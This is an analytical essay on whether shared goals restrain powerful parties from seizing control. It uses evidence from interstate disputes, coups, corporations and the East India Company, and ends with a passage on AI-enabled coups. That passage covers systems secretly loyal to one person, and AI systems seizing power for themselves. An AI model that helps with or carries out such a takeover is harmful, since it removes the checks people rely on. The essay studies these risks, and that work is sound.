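Gartzke's 2000 study used about 17,900 observations, each of one pair of states in one year between 1950 and 1985. He recorded whether the two had a militarised dispute, which could be a threat, a show of force, a use of force or a war. He held constant how democratic the two states were, their economic growth, alliances and relative power, how much they traded, and whether they were neighbours. He also used the previous year's votes, so that a new dispute couldn't affect the votes that were supposed to predict it. (This doesn't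 remove the problem entirely, because rivalries can last for decades and last year's votes may reflect an older quarrel.)

The pairs of states that voted least alike were almost three times as likely to have a dispute as pairs with average similarity. The pairs that voted most alike were 57% less likely than average to have one, so the risk was almost seven times as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. The most democratic pairs were 23% less likely than average to have a dispute, but democracy's effect was no longer statistically significant once Gartzke controlled for voting similarity.

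About 4 per cent of the observations in this dataset had a dispute, which puts the yearly risk very roughly at 12 per cent for the most opposed pairs of governments and 2 per cent for the most similar. Even the most opposed pairs went about seven years out of eight without any threat of force, so most restraint in a given year doesn't seem to need similar goals. But if each year were independent, the chance of at least one dispute in twenty years would be about 92 per cent for the most opposed pairs and about 30 per cent for the most similar. Disputes come in clusters, so the real gap is probably smaller. Most disputes are threats and skirmishes rather than attempts at takeover.

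The effect also varies with the statistical method. In Gartzke's main model, a rise of 0.1 in affinity lowers the odds of a dispute by about 11 per cent (a log-odds coefficient of −1.13). When he used a method that allows for dependence between observations of the same pair of states, the effect was still significant but about half as large.

Sharing a border matters at least as much as voting alike. In the same model, the odds of a dispute are about 6.3 times as high for neighbours, which include states separated by less than 150 miles of water. Neighbours also tend to vote more alike than other pairs, by about 0.13 on the affinity scale when other things are equal, but this extra similarity would lower the odds of a dispute by only about 13 per cent. Neighbours often have a similar outlook on the world, but they are also the states most likely to want the same land, as Francis I and Charles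 V did.

Cultural similarity seems to matter less. The political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that future conflicts would mostly be between civilisations, such as the Western and the Islamic. Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, tested this on disputes from 1950 to 1992 and found that states from different civilisations were no more likely to come into conflict than states from the same one. Distance, power, alliances, democracy and trade explained disputes much better. If civilisations are a fair proxy for what citizens value, this is evidence against the idea that similar values keep the peace, but it is little evidence either way on whether compatible goals do.

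None of these tests quite matches the fourth premise, because having fewer disputes is different from passing up a chance to dominate. A weak state that gives in to every demand may never have a dispute, as Fearon's model suggests, and in most pairs neither state could have taken over the other. A better test would include only pairs where one side could easily have won, and measure whether the stronger side gained control less often when the two sides' goals were closer. Holding power constant isn't enough, because it gives one average effect across all pairs, while the alignment hypothesis is about what shared goals do when little else protects the weaker side.

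### Whether democracy makes goals similar

Much of this research began as an argument about the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely fight each other. Farber and Gowa (1995), in *Common Interests or Common Polities?*, suspected that the cause was common interests rather than democracy. They found that democracies had fewer disputes with each other than other pairs of states did after 1945, but not before 1914 or between the world wars. In those earlier periods, democracies went to war with each other about as often as other pairs did, and before 1914 they had serious disputes short of war more often. Farber and Gowa used alliances as a sign of common interests and found that changes in interests matched the pattern of disputes in two of the three periods.

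After 1945, many democracies shared an enemy. France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union, so neither could risk fighting the other. Their interests coincided, but only because of an outside threat, which makes this explanation closer to balancing than to mutual regard. Gowa later concluded in a book that there was no reason to expect the democratic peace to outlast the Cold War, but in western Europe it has continued for more than thirty years since the Cold War ended.

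Other researchers disagree about the earlier periods. In *Is the liberal peace just an artifact of cold war interests?*, Oneal and Russett (1999) used trade data for sixteen countries from 1870 to 1989 and found that democracy and trade reduced disputes both before and after the Second World War, while alliances had only a weak effect. In *The Kantian Peace*, they reached a similar conclusion for 1885 to 1992.

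In 1998 Gartzke argued in *Kant We All Just Get Along* that similar preferences, as measured by UN votes, accounted for the lack of conflict between democracies. Oneal and Russett agreed that votes predict disputes, but argued that democracy and trade shape how states vote. They found that democracy, trade and their other variables explained 42 per cent of the variation in how similarly states voted. On their view, democracies have little to fight about partly because they are democracies. Controlling for votes would then leave out the part of democracy's effect on conflict that comes from making states' preferences more similar.

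Gartzke replied by isolating the part of affinity that their variables couldn't explain. Suppose two states' governments, trade and other characteristics predict an affinity of 0.6, but their actual affinity is 0.8. The leftover 0.2 can't be due to democracy or trade, at least as the model measures them. When he replaced affinity with these leftovers in the model of disputes, they predicted peace about as strongly.

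This shows that similar voting predicts peace among states that are equally democratic and trade equally. But it doesn't refute Oneal and Russett, because democracy's effect became statistically significant again in the same model. The model included only the part of affinity that democracy and the other variables don't explain, so any effect of the similarity that democracy predicts was attributed to democracy, as Oneal and Russett said it should be. Gartzke then split democracy in the same way. Wealth, alliances and a few other variables explained about 45 per cent of it, and the effect of the unexplained part narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055, against the usual threshold of 0.05). He also found no significant effect on peace from the part of affinity that democracy and the other variables do explain. However, that part is hard to separate statistically from the variables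 used to predict it, and its margin of error was more than five times that of the unexplained part of affinity.

Both sides accept that governments with similar preferences have fewer disputes. The fourth premise depends less on whether democracy made those preferences similar than on whether the preferences restrain the governments. Trade is more of a problem for the premise, because two governments that profit from each other may vote together to stay on good terms. Some of the apparent effect of shared goals would then be an effect of incentives.

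Gartzke argues in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all reduce conflict, and together explain the effect usually credited to democracy. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013) describes a similar result by Michael Mousseau, who found no significant effect of democracy on peace. Allan Dafoe objected that capitalism and democracy overlap only moderately, so Mousseau's result removes just 26 per cent of pairs of democracies from the democratic peace.

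These results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. When Häge repeated Gartzke's 2007 analysis, he found that scores corrected for chance could lead to substantially different conclusions from the S score. He found the same in two other studies, which had used alliances. Similar preferences and peace are probably linked, but the size of the link is uncertain, and a researcher's choice of formula can affect whether it shows up.

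### Why democracies might spare each other

The democratic peace has two standard explanations. One is that people in democracies are used to settling quarrels by voting and compromise, and expect other democracies to do the same. The other is that democratic leaders need the consent of parliaments and of voters, who would have to pay for a war and fight in it. Public debate also makes a surprise attack harder.

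Democratic institutions constrain a leader who wants a war. They raise C and F, and they lower p by giving the other side time to prepare. They could hold back a president with very strange goals, as long as he needed other people's consent. Shared norms are closer to alignment, but a government can follow a norm against attacking fellow democracies without giving any weight to their citizens' welfare. Such a norm fits best in C, like the soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd, and an AI system might not share it.

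Mousseau (1997), in *Democracy and Militarized Interstate Collaboration*, offers some support for the explanation based on norms. From the Napoleonic era to the end of the Cold War, pairs of democracies were more likely than other pairs of states to be on the same side at the start of a militarised dispute, even after he controlled for alliances and distance. The need for voters' consent doesn't easily explain why a government would join a war on another democracy's side, though it might explain why a government avoids one.

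If institutions kept democracies from fighting, they should also restrain a democracy against dictatorships, because voters suffer from a war whoever the enemy is. But according to Gartzke, most quantitative studies find that democracies are not much less warlike than other states in general. A defender of the institutional explanation could answer that peace requires caution on both sides. Gartzke finds it odd that both explanations assume democracies have as many reasons to fight each other as other states do, but something stops them. He thinks it more likely that democracies disagree with each other less often or less intensely, which would mean their goals are more compatible.

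But similarity can't be the whole explanation, or two harsh dictatorships would be as safe from each other as two democracies. Ratner, in *Checking in on Democratic Peace, Part II*, describes research by David Altman and colleagues, who measured democracy on a continuous scale. Similar scores alone didn't prevent conflict, and strongly democratic pairs seemed to avoid it better than strongly autocratic ones. Ratner suggests that each government may need to understand how the other makes decisions. If so, two governments with opposed goals could also keep the peace by understanding each other well enough.

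The democratic peace also doesn't rule out takeovers without open war. In 1954 the CIA organised the overthrow of Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, and a military government replaced him. American voters couldn't withhold their consent because nobody told them about the operation. The norms explanation doesn't easily account for the United States helping to destroy an elected government. The institutional explanation fits better, since institutions restrain leaders only when other people know what those leaders are doing.

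### Security communities

The best evidence for the alignment hypothesis probably comes from groups of states that no longer see one another as possible enemies. In a 1957 study of the North Atlantic area, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues called these *security communities*. Members still have disputes, but they trust that nobody will settle them by fighting, and they don't prepare for war with one another. Deutsch argued that states can form such a community while staying independent if they have compatible political values, respond to each other's needs and can predict each other's behaviour. He also thought members develop a sense of belonging together, a "we-feeling".

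The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada and much stronger armed forces, yet Canada leaves most of their long border undefended. Deterrence and balancing don't explain this peace very well, because Canada has no nuclear weapons, could hardly win a war against the United States, and has allies who would struggle to defend it. But the United States already gets most of what it might want from Canada through trade and joint defence, so G is small, and it would be hard to govern 40 million people who didn't want to be Americans.

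If shared identity caused the peace between the United States and Britain, the identity should have come before the peace. Americans and the British colonists in Canada mostly spoke the same language and had similar religions in 1812, but that didn't prevent the United States from invading. The two countries' last war ended in 1815, but the American armed forces were still planning for another more than a century later. In 1930 they approved a plan that included an invasion of Canada.

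The Scandinavian countries were also culturally similar long before war between them became as hard to imagine as it is today. Danes, Norwegians and Swedes had related languages and the same Lutheran religion for centuries while Denmark and Sweden fought each other repeatedly. The last of these wars ended in 1814. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both sides mobilised troops before they agreed to a settlement, which included a demilitarised zone along the border.

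Peace between France and Germany mostly came before the school exchanges, town twinnings and widespread sense of being European. In 1951, the two countries agreed with four others to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The last German occupation of France had ended only a few years earlier. At the time, West Germany had no army, foreign troops were stationed there, and both countries feared the Soviet Union.

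These cases suggest that identity did little to start the peace but may help maintain it. Once people have lived without war for two generations, they trade, marry and study across the border, and an attack would harm people they know. α rises and G falls, and many officials would refuse to take part. If constraints later weakened, this regard for the other side might still restrain a strong state for some time. Such communities are mixed evidence for the fourth premise. They support the claim that alignment can restrain a strong state, but they also suggest that alignment is partly a product of earlier restraint, which had other causes.

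We also can't be sure how firm these communities are until one of their members has a reason to break with the others. Some scholars had described ASEAN as an emerging security community before Thailand and Cambodia fought in 2025. In January of that year, President-elect Trump said he might use "economic force" to make Canada part of the United States. That statement and his later threats over Greenland show that one leader can question an expectation of peace that most people on both sides had long taken for granted.

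## Why armies and corporations rarely seize the state

Soldiers usually grow up in the country they defend, speak its language and have relatives among its civilians. If shared goals or concern for others restrain any powerful group, they should restrain armies. An army that attacks its own country also has less to fear from its victims than a foreign invader does, because they have no other army to defend them.

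*The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver 1996) describes a society's need for a military strong enough to do whatever civilians ask but obedient enough to do only what they authorise. These requirements are hard to reconcile because a force that can stop an invasion could usually arrest the cabinet too.

### How often armies try

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas had 145, and Europe had 12.

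Powell and Thyne's count of coup attempts had reached 490 by July 2023, including 244 successes, according to The Hindu. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported that, within eight weeks in late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed to do so in Benin. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect to revise the data substantially. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 880 successful and failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, plus 281 conspiracies.

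In a typical year, very few armies try to overthrow their governments. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* records 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, an average of about one per country every 24 years. Over several decades, though, the record gives much weaker support to the second premise, that strong groups mostly refrain. Pew Research Center (2017) counted 77 countries with at least one successful coup since the Second World War. At their peak, coups changed governments as often as elections did, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*.

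Powell and Thyne's count also leaves out some takeovers. It excludes leaders who seize extra powers while already in office, as South Korea's president tried to do when he declared martial law in December 2024. It also excludes most military pressure, as when Argentina's armed forces made the cabinet resign in 1959 but let the president stay. Some coups, however, don't lead to lasting control. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

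Failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so officers with poor prospects mostly don't try. The success rate of about one half therefore doesn't show that a typical army would have an even chance. Even so, one half is low for the takeover condition. If C is 10, a selfish group attempts a coup at p = 0.5 only when G exceeds F by more than 20. Some plotters probably overrate their chances, and others have little to lose because they expect the government to dismiss or arrest them anyway. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in 2023 when Bazoum was reportedly about to replace him.

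Coups are much more common in poor countries. The economists John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that a successful coup was about twenty times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. There is no obvious reason why soldiers in poor countries would share fewer goals with their compatriots. But an officer has more to gain from running the government where it controls most of the good jobs and money.

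Whether a country has had a coup before also matters. allAfrica's *The Coup Costs More Than the Corruption It Claims to Fix* reports that about seven in ten African countries that had one successful coup later had another. It lists nine African countries, some richer and some poorer, that have had no successful coup since 1990. Benin had nine coup attempts in its first fifteen years of independence, then none between January 1975 and December 2025. It seems unlikely that its soldiers suddenly came to share civilians' goals.

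### Professional duty and shared values

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is the classic argument that soldiers obey civilians out of duty. Huntington argued that if civilians let officers run purely military matters, a professional officer corps would stay out of politics in return. This doesn't require officers to share civilians' values. He thought military men were naturally more conservative than liberal American society, and that they obeyed because obedience was part of their profession. He did not think the law explained much of this obedience either, and *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956) argued that the American Constitution had come to obstruct civilian control. In the takeover condition, professional duty belongs in C, like the soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd.

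In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz came closer to the alignment hypothesis. He argued that armies were becoming more like civilian organisations, and that officers would be easier to control if they stayed close to the society they served. If he was right, civilian control should weaken as officers' views diverge from civilians'.

Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn looked for such a gap in 1998 and 1999, when they surveyed American officers, civilian leaders and members of the public. The officers were considerably more conservative than the civilian leaders, and nearly two thirds called themselves Republicans, compared with about a third of senior officers in a 1976 survey. Many officers also thought that civilian society was in moral decline. Yet nobody seriously expected a coup. Feaver and Kohn worried more about milder disobedience, because many officers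 thought they should *insist* on things like an exit strategy before a war, rather than merely advise. This suggests that an army can leave civilians in power without agreeing closely with them, though the gap was far smaller than it could be between people and an agent with alien goals.

American officers also obeyed when Huntington's conditions didn't hold. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that civilians had regularly interfered in military matters during the Cold War and that officers had become more political. He explained their obedience partly by constraints, treating officers as employees who work or shirk depending on how closely their employer watches them and what happens if they are caught. Feaver's *Right or Wrong?* (2025) puts more emphasis on norms, above all the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. Officers need this norm mainly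 when they disagree with the government, so it can restrain them even when their goals conflict with the government's.

Such norms can fail once different people are in command. Chile's army had a reputation for professionalism and had stayed out of government for decades. In 1970 its head, General René Schneider, insisted that it accept whichever president Congress chose, even the socialist Salvador Allende. Plotters fatally shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him. In 1973, under another commander, the army overthrew Allende and kept power until 1990.

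### Why officers wait for one another

Even an officer who wants to overthrow the government has to guess what his colleagues will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He concluded that a coup is largely a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do. Officers don't want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side, so they join whichever side they expect to win, sometimes against their own politics. Plotters therefore try to capture the radio or television station early, to convince the rest of the military that the coup has already succeeded.

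Suppose ten commanders all want to replace the government, and a coup will succeed if at least six of them join. If it succeeds, those who joined gain 10 each and those who stayed out gain 2. If it fails, those who joined lose 40 each and the others lose nothing. A commander who acts alone is certain to lose 40, so if each expects the others to stay out, none will act, even though all ten would gain from a successful coup.

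The table shows what one commander can expect if each of the other nine independently has the same chance of joining.

| Chance that each colleague joins | Expected gain from joining | Expected gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15.0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | −3.3 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 1.8 |

A commander who thinks each colleague is 60 per cent likely to join a coup will stay out, but at 70 per cent he will join. His goals are the same in both cases. Someone who watched ten such officers stay in their barracks for thirty years might easily think they were loyal, even if each stayed only because he doubted that enough of the others would join.

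The loyalty of most officers can help prevent a coup even if a few have completely different goals, because it affects what those few expect. If seven of ten officers would never join a coup, the other three can't succeed however much they want to, and they probably know it. A defender of the alignment hypothesis can reasonably count this in its favour, but the three are restrained by their low chance of success.

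If Singh is right, generals should succeed more often than sergeants, because other soldiers are more likely to believe that a general's coup will work. He found that generals' attempts succeeded about two thirds of the time, while attempts from the lower ranks succeeded less than a third of the time. High-ranking officers are also the largest group among coup leaders (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026, *Coup leaders*). This doesn't fit well with the idea that coups happen mainly where soldiers' interests conflict most with the government's, because ordinary soldiers usually have more to complain about than generals.

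The coup attempt in Benin went much as Singh would expect. About a dozen plotters captured the national television station and took the country's two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the regional bloc ECOWAS deployed troops. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, any soldiers who were still undecided then concluded that the government would win.

### Dividing and paying the army

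Rulers who distrust their soldiers often create separate forces, such as a presidential guard or an armed police, so that no commander can be sure a coup would succeed. Niger shows the value and the danger of this. In August 2026, frontline soldiers and junior officers who had borne the burden of a long war against jihadists apparently tried to overthrow Tchiani's military government (allAfrica, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, 2026). The presidential guard defeated them with help from Russian forces, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. But three years earlier, the same guard had put Tchiani in power by arresting the president it was supposed to protect.

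The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke an attempt. Regular officers who see their position weakening may attempt a coup while they still can, much like a state that attacks a rising rival.

Governments also buy loyalty with pay and privileges. Egypt's armed forces run factories, farms and construction companies, so their officers can live well without governing, which lowers G. But an army can also seize power to protect its privileges. Egypt's generals removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, partly because they didn't trust him to leave them and their interests alone.

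### How citizens can bind a ruler

A general who captures the capital still needs people to pay taxes, run the ports and go to work. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explains how this dependence can restrain even a ruler who cares only about himself. In his model, a ruler facing two groups of citizens can stay in power with the support of one, but not if both resist him.

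Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 8 units of wealth a year, and the ruler can take 3 from either. Resisting costs a group 1 unit, and the theft fails if both resist. If the ruler robs A and gives 1 of the 3 units to B, B will have 9 if it keeps quiet and 7 if it helps A resist. If B thinks only about this year, it will keep quiet, and next year the ruler can rob B and bribe A.

B may help A if it thinks further ahead. Without joint resistance, the ruler would rob B in about half of all years, leaving it with 5, and bribe it in the other half, leaving it with 9, for an average of 7. If the two groups reliably defend each other, the ruler has no reason to try robbing either, and B keeps 8 every year. Helping A therefore means B gives up 2 this year and gains 1 in every later year. If B values each year at 90 per cent of the year before, those later gains are worth 9 today, so B should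 help.

This would work on any ruler who wanted to stay in power and needed the citizens' support, whatever his other goals. The two groups don't have to like each other, but they do have to agree on what counts as robbery, because B won't resist if it thinks A deserved to lose the money. Weingast argues that constitutions and political pacts help by settling the limits on a ruler in advance. One of his examples is England in 1688. James II's Tory supporters had put up with royal attacks on their Whig rivals, but joined those rivals against him once he attacked the Tories too. After he fled, the two parties agreed on a list of things no king could do.

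In this model, similar values matter only among the citizens. They make joint resistance easier to organise, and the prospect of resistance restrains the ruler whether or not he shares those values. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed the nationalist Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on a general strike, and many civil servants ignored his orders. Kapp gave up after four days, although no army fought him.

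### Why companies don't rule

Corporations have much less opportunity than armies to seize a state. Grace's corporation argument relies on how much intelligence a large company has, but seizing a state also takes force. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, more than the United States has in its active armed forces. But Walmart's staff are unarmed, they can resign, and most are citizens of the country they would be helping to overthrow. Almost all of them would probably refuse an order to occupy a state capitol. Customers could also shop elsewhere, and the government could freeze the company's bank accounts. Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year, about a tenth of what the federal government spends.

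A company with soldiers is more dangerous, but it still needs others to join it. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Russian mercenary company Wagner, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He said he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not the president. Hardly any regular troops joined him, though few tried to stop him either. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

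A company that faces a weak state may also not need to govern it. In 1911 the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray paid for mercenaries who helped bring down the government of Honduras, and the next president gave him land and tax concessions. Zemurray then had little more to gain from running the country himself.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600, did come to rule a country. At first it mostly traded in India, because the Mughal Empire was too strong to fight. The Company went to war with the empire in 1686 and lost, and it had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. In the following century the empire broke up into rival states, which improved the Company's chances. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive's army of about 3,000 men defeated the far larger army of the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. Clive had made a secret deal with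 one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. A famine began four years later and killed a large part of the population, perhaps several million people, but the Company kept collecting taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

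The East India Company never tried to conquer Britain, where it faced a much stronger state. Instead it lobbied Parliament and lent the government money, and some of its men bought seats in the House of Commons. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled.

This contrast alone can't separate values from opportunity, because the Company's directors lived among British people and probably cared more about them than about Bengalis. The Company's change of behaviour within India is better evidence. It wanted profit in both 1686 and 1765, and nothing suggests that it cared more about Indians in the earlier period. The biggest change was in the strength of the states it faced.

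Some people in Britain cared about the East India Company's subjects. The politician Edmund Burke spent years prosecuting its former governor-general, Warren Hastings, for abuses in India, though the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. But Burke could put him on trial only because Parliament had power over the Company's men, a power the people of Bengal lacked.

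## Whether restraint would last if one party became far more powerful

Most of the groups described so far would have risked heavy losses by attempting a takeover. A party with a decisive advantage would not face that risk, so it would attempt a takeover whenever G > αL. New capabilities could also raise both G and L. A medieval king who conquered his neighbours could tax them and change their religion, but he couldn't redesign their minds or take apart their planet. A ruler who could do these things might gain far more from control, and his subjects might lose far more.

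### Why people who agree today might not agree later

AI Impacts sets out an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by making some humans much more powerful, even if the AI did exactly what those humans wanted. It claims that people who broadly agree about what is good in today's world may want very different things once they can have almost anything. For example, a Christian and a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might both work to reduce poverty now. With far more control, the utilitarian might replace human beings with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a terrible loss.

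Abundance would settle the dispute between the painter and the cube-maker because each had a limited job. It wouldn't settle this one, because the utilitarian could always use another star to power more pleasure.

In a 2018 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explained how such a split could stay hidden. Scandinavians come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin Americans do when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. Children learn the word "happy" from clear examples of who is happy, such as a millionaire with a loving family, and who isn't, such as a prisoner in constant pain. Two children could learn slightly different rules from the same examples and not notice until somebody asked whether Finns or Costa Ricans were happier. Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. He compares moral systems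 to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stations and then run to opposite ends of the region.

He starts from the statistical fact that the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip, even though arm strength and grip strength are closely related. This fact alone doesn't lead to catastrophe. Suppose two people score a million possible futures, their scores follow normal distributions, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The first person's favourite future will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her own scores. By the second person's scores it will be about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4 standard deviations above average, only slightly below his own favourite. So each could live quite happily in the future the other would choose.

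The argument works only if the correlation breaks down outside familiar cases. If it falls to zero there, the first person's favourite future is no better than a random one for the second, and if it becomes negative, her favourite could be among his worst. Alexander thinks something like this happens. He says a religious person would see a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination, not as the second-best outcome. Carlsmith discusses the same breakdown in a 2024 essay and warns that writers on AI risk need to say much more about when and why it would occur.

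The examples also use pure versions of moral theories, which few people hold. Alexander says his own intuitions favor following all the theories at once, so he dislikes any future that takes one of them to its extreme. A ruler like him might avoid extremes, as one of his readers recommended. The argument is more worrying when applied to the minority who would follow a single principle wherever it led, and a decisive advantage would let one of them act without persuading anyone else.

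### Whether reflection would bring people together

In a 2008 essay on the psychological unity of humankind, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that natural selection can't build complex machinery out of rare genes. Suppose a system in the brain needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only 1 person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the system would hardly ever work and selection couldn't favour it. Complex machinery must therefore be almost universal in a species like ours, and people differ mainly in its details.

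Shared psychological machinery doesn't make people's goals compatible, though. Ambition and love of one's own children are among the most universal human motives, and both give people reasons to fight. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that more knowledge would settle only some disputes. It settled the one over leaded petrol because people with opposite views of regulation all wanted to protect children from brain damage. Yudkowsky and Soares think complete agreement is too much to expect even if everybody knew all the facts, but that most people would surely choose to stop everyone from dying.

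Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient hypothesis, so far undefended, that most people would reach similar enough values if they reflected long enough. He asks whether humans might be "paperclippers" to one another, meaning agents that would fill the universe with things of no value to others. The term comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky argued that a future without boredom, in which minds repeat one perfect experience forever, would have lost nearly all its value. By that standard, some of Carlsmith's friends are paperclippers, because they would be content with such a future.

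Soares has argued that AI systems' goals could go badly wrong because their minds will be messy and will resolve their inner conflicts in ways that depend on small details. Carlsmith replies that this is also true of human minds. People start out closer to each other than to an AI system, but nobody has shown how close they need to be. Carlsmith still thinks a great many people would do far better with power than an AI that filled the world with paperclips, and wouldn't kill everyone. He doesn't conclude that most people would be disastrous rulers.

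In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill also doubt that present agreement would last. They point out that people with very different ideals all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. Once people have plenty of both, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and may disagree. People also conform under pressure, so a ruler whom nobody could pressure would have less reason to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

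Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a partly random walk in which people are close together now because they have barely started. If two people start at the same spot and each takes n one-metre steps in random directions, they typically end up √(2n) metres apart, or about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. The comparison assumes that reflection has no particular destination. If some moral views are correct and good arguments lead towards them, reflection could bring people's views closer together.

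But AI systems and aliens might reach the same views through such arguments. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it more likely that nearly all kinds of minds would converge, or that hardly any would, than that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems. This is a problem for the alignment hypothesis, which treats human goals as a special case. Its defenders can answer that Moorhouse and MacAskill require very close agreement, enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. People could fall far short of that and still agree not to enslave each other.

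Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade would help less between groups that each want everything, especially if they care about the same thing in incompatible ways, like two religions that worship different gods. Some groups might extort concessions by threatening to do what others most hate.

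A party with a decisive advantage could take all the galaxies. The minority in the example gets a good deal only if it has something to offer or can make trouble, and for this reason the Forethought essay lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to compromise. Without either, everyone else depends on the ruler's generosity, which might be greater than usual because very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves. The essay estimates that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent. Under the simple formula used earlier for dictator games, that share implies an α of about 0.07, close to the estimate from foreign aid.

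A ruler who owned several galaxies could make everyone on Earth extremely rich by giving away 6 per cent of what he owned. A very small α might therefore be enough to keep people comfortable, but they would still have no say in how they lived.

### Rule by another person as the standard

Grace questions whether small differences in values matter so much. She expects people's values to differ somewhat even after any amount of reflection, so she treats "human values" as a region instead of a single point. The same person might end up in different parts of this region depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside the region, its rule would be no worse, on average, than rule by another human. Anyone who expects doom therefore has to argue that AI systems' values will fall too far outside the region, and nobody knows how far that is.

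This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI system's values must be exactly right. It is less reassuring about takeover, because most people would also object to being ruled forever by another human. If the argument from variance in human values is correct, the region includes futures that many people would find catastrophic. If 5 per cent of people would rule disastrously, a ruler drawn at random from the region, human or artificial, would bring a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The risk would be higher if such people were more likely than others to seek power.

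The world has mostly avoided that risk because no single person has ever controlled it. Carlsmith likewise argues that people today live together without ever having shared one set of goals. They rely heavily on checks and balances so that they don't have to find out what everyone else would do as a dictator. He allows that shared norms also help.

### When a ruler no longer needs soldiers

One person could come close to a decisive advantage if machines took over the jobs that a ruler now needs people for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Today even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. AI systems better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking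 into computers could make many of these people unnecessary. Someone seizing power this way might build systems loyal only to himself, hide such loyalties in systems other people used, or keep the most capable systems to himself.

Suppose a coup needs five senior people, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all five agree is about 1 per cent. If one of them has machines that can do the other four's jobs, the coup needs only his agreement, and its likelihood rises to 40 per cent. He also no longer has to guess what his fellow officers will do, an uncertainty that usually stops would-be plotters from acting.

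Nobody's goals change in this example. The four officials restrained the fifth because they cared about their compatriots or feared prison. So concern for others may protect a country mainly because many of the people whose help a ruler needs have it, even if the ruler has very little. This gives the alignment hypothesis some support, but it also means the protection could disappear without people becoming less kind. Developers could restore part of it by training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, provided the person planning the coup couldn't retrain them.

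A takeover by a human could also turn into a takeover by AI. One commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust his AI systems with the power to seize a country, and could hardly use other people to control those systems. If the AI systems had goals of their own, they could then very easily seize power for themselves.

### What different kinds of restraint imply for AI

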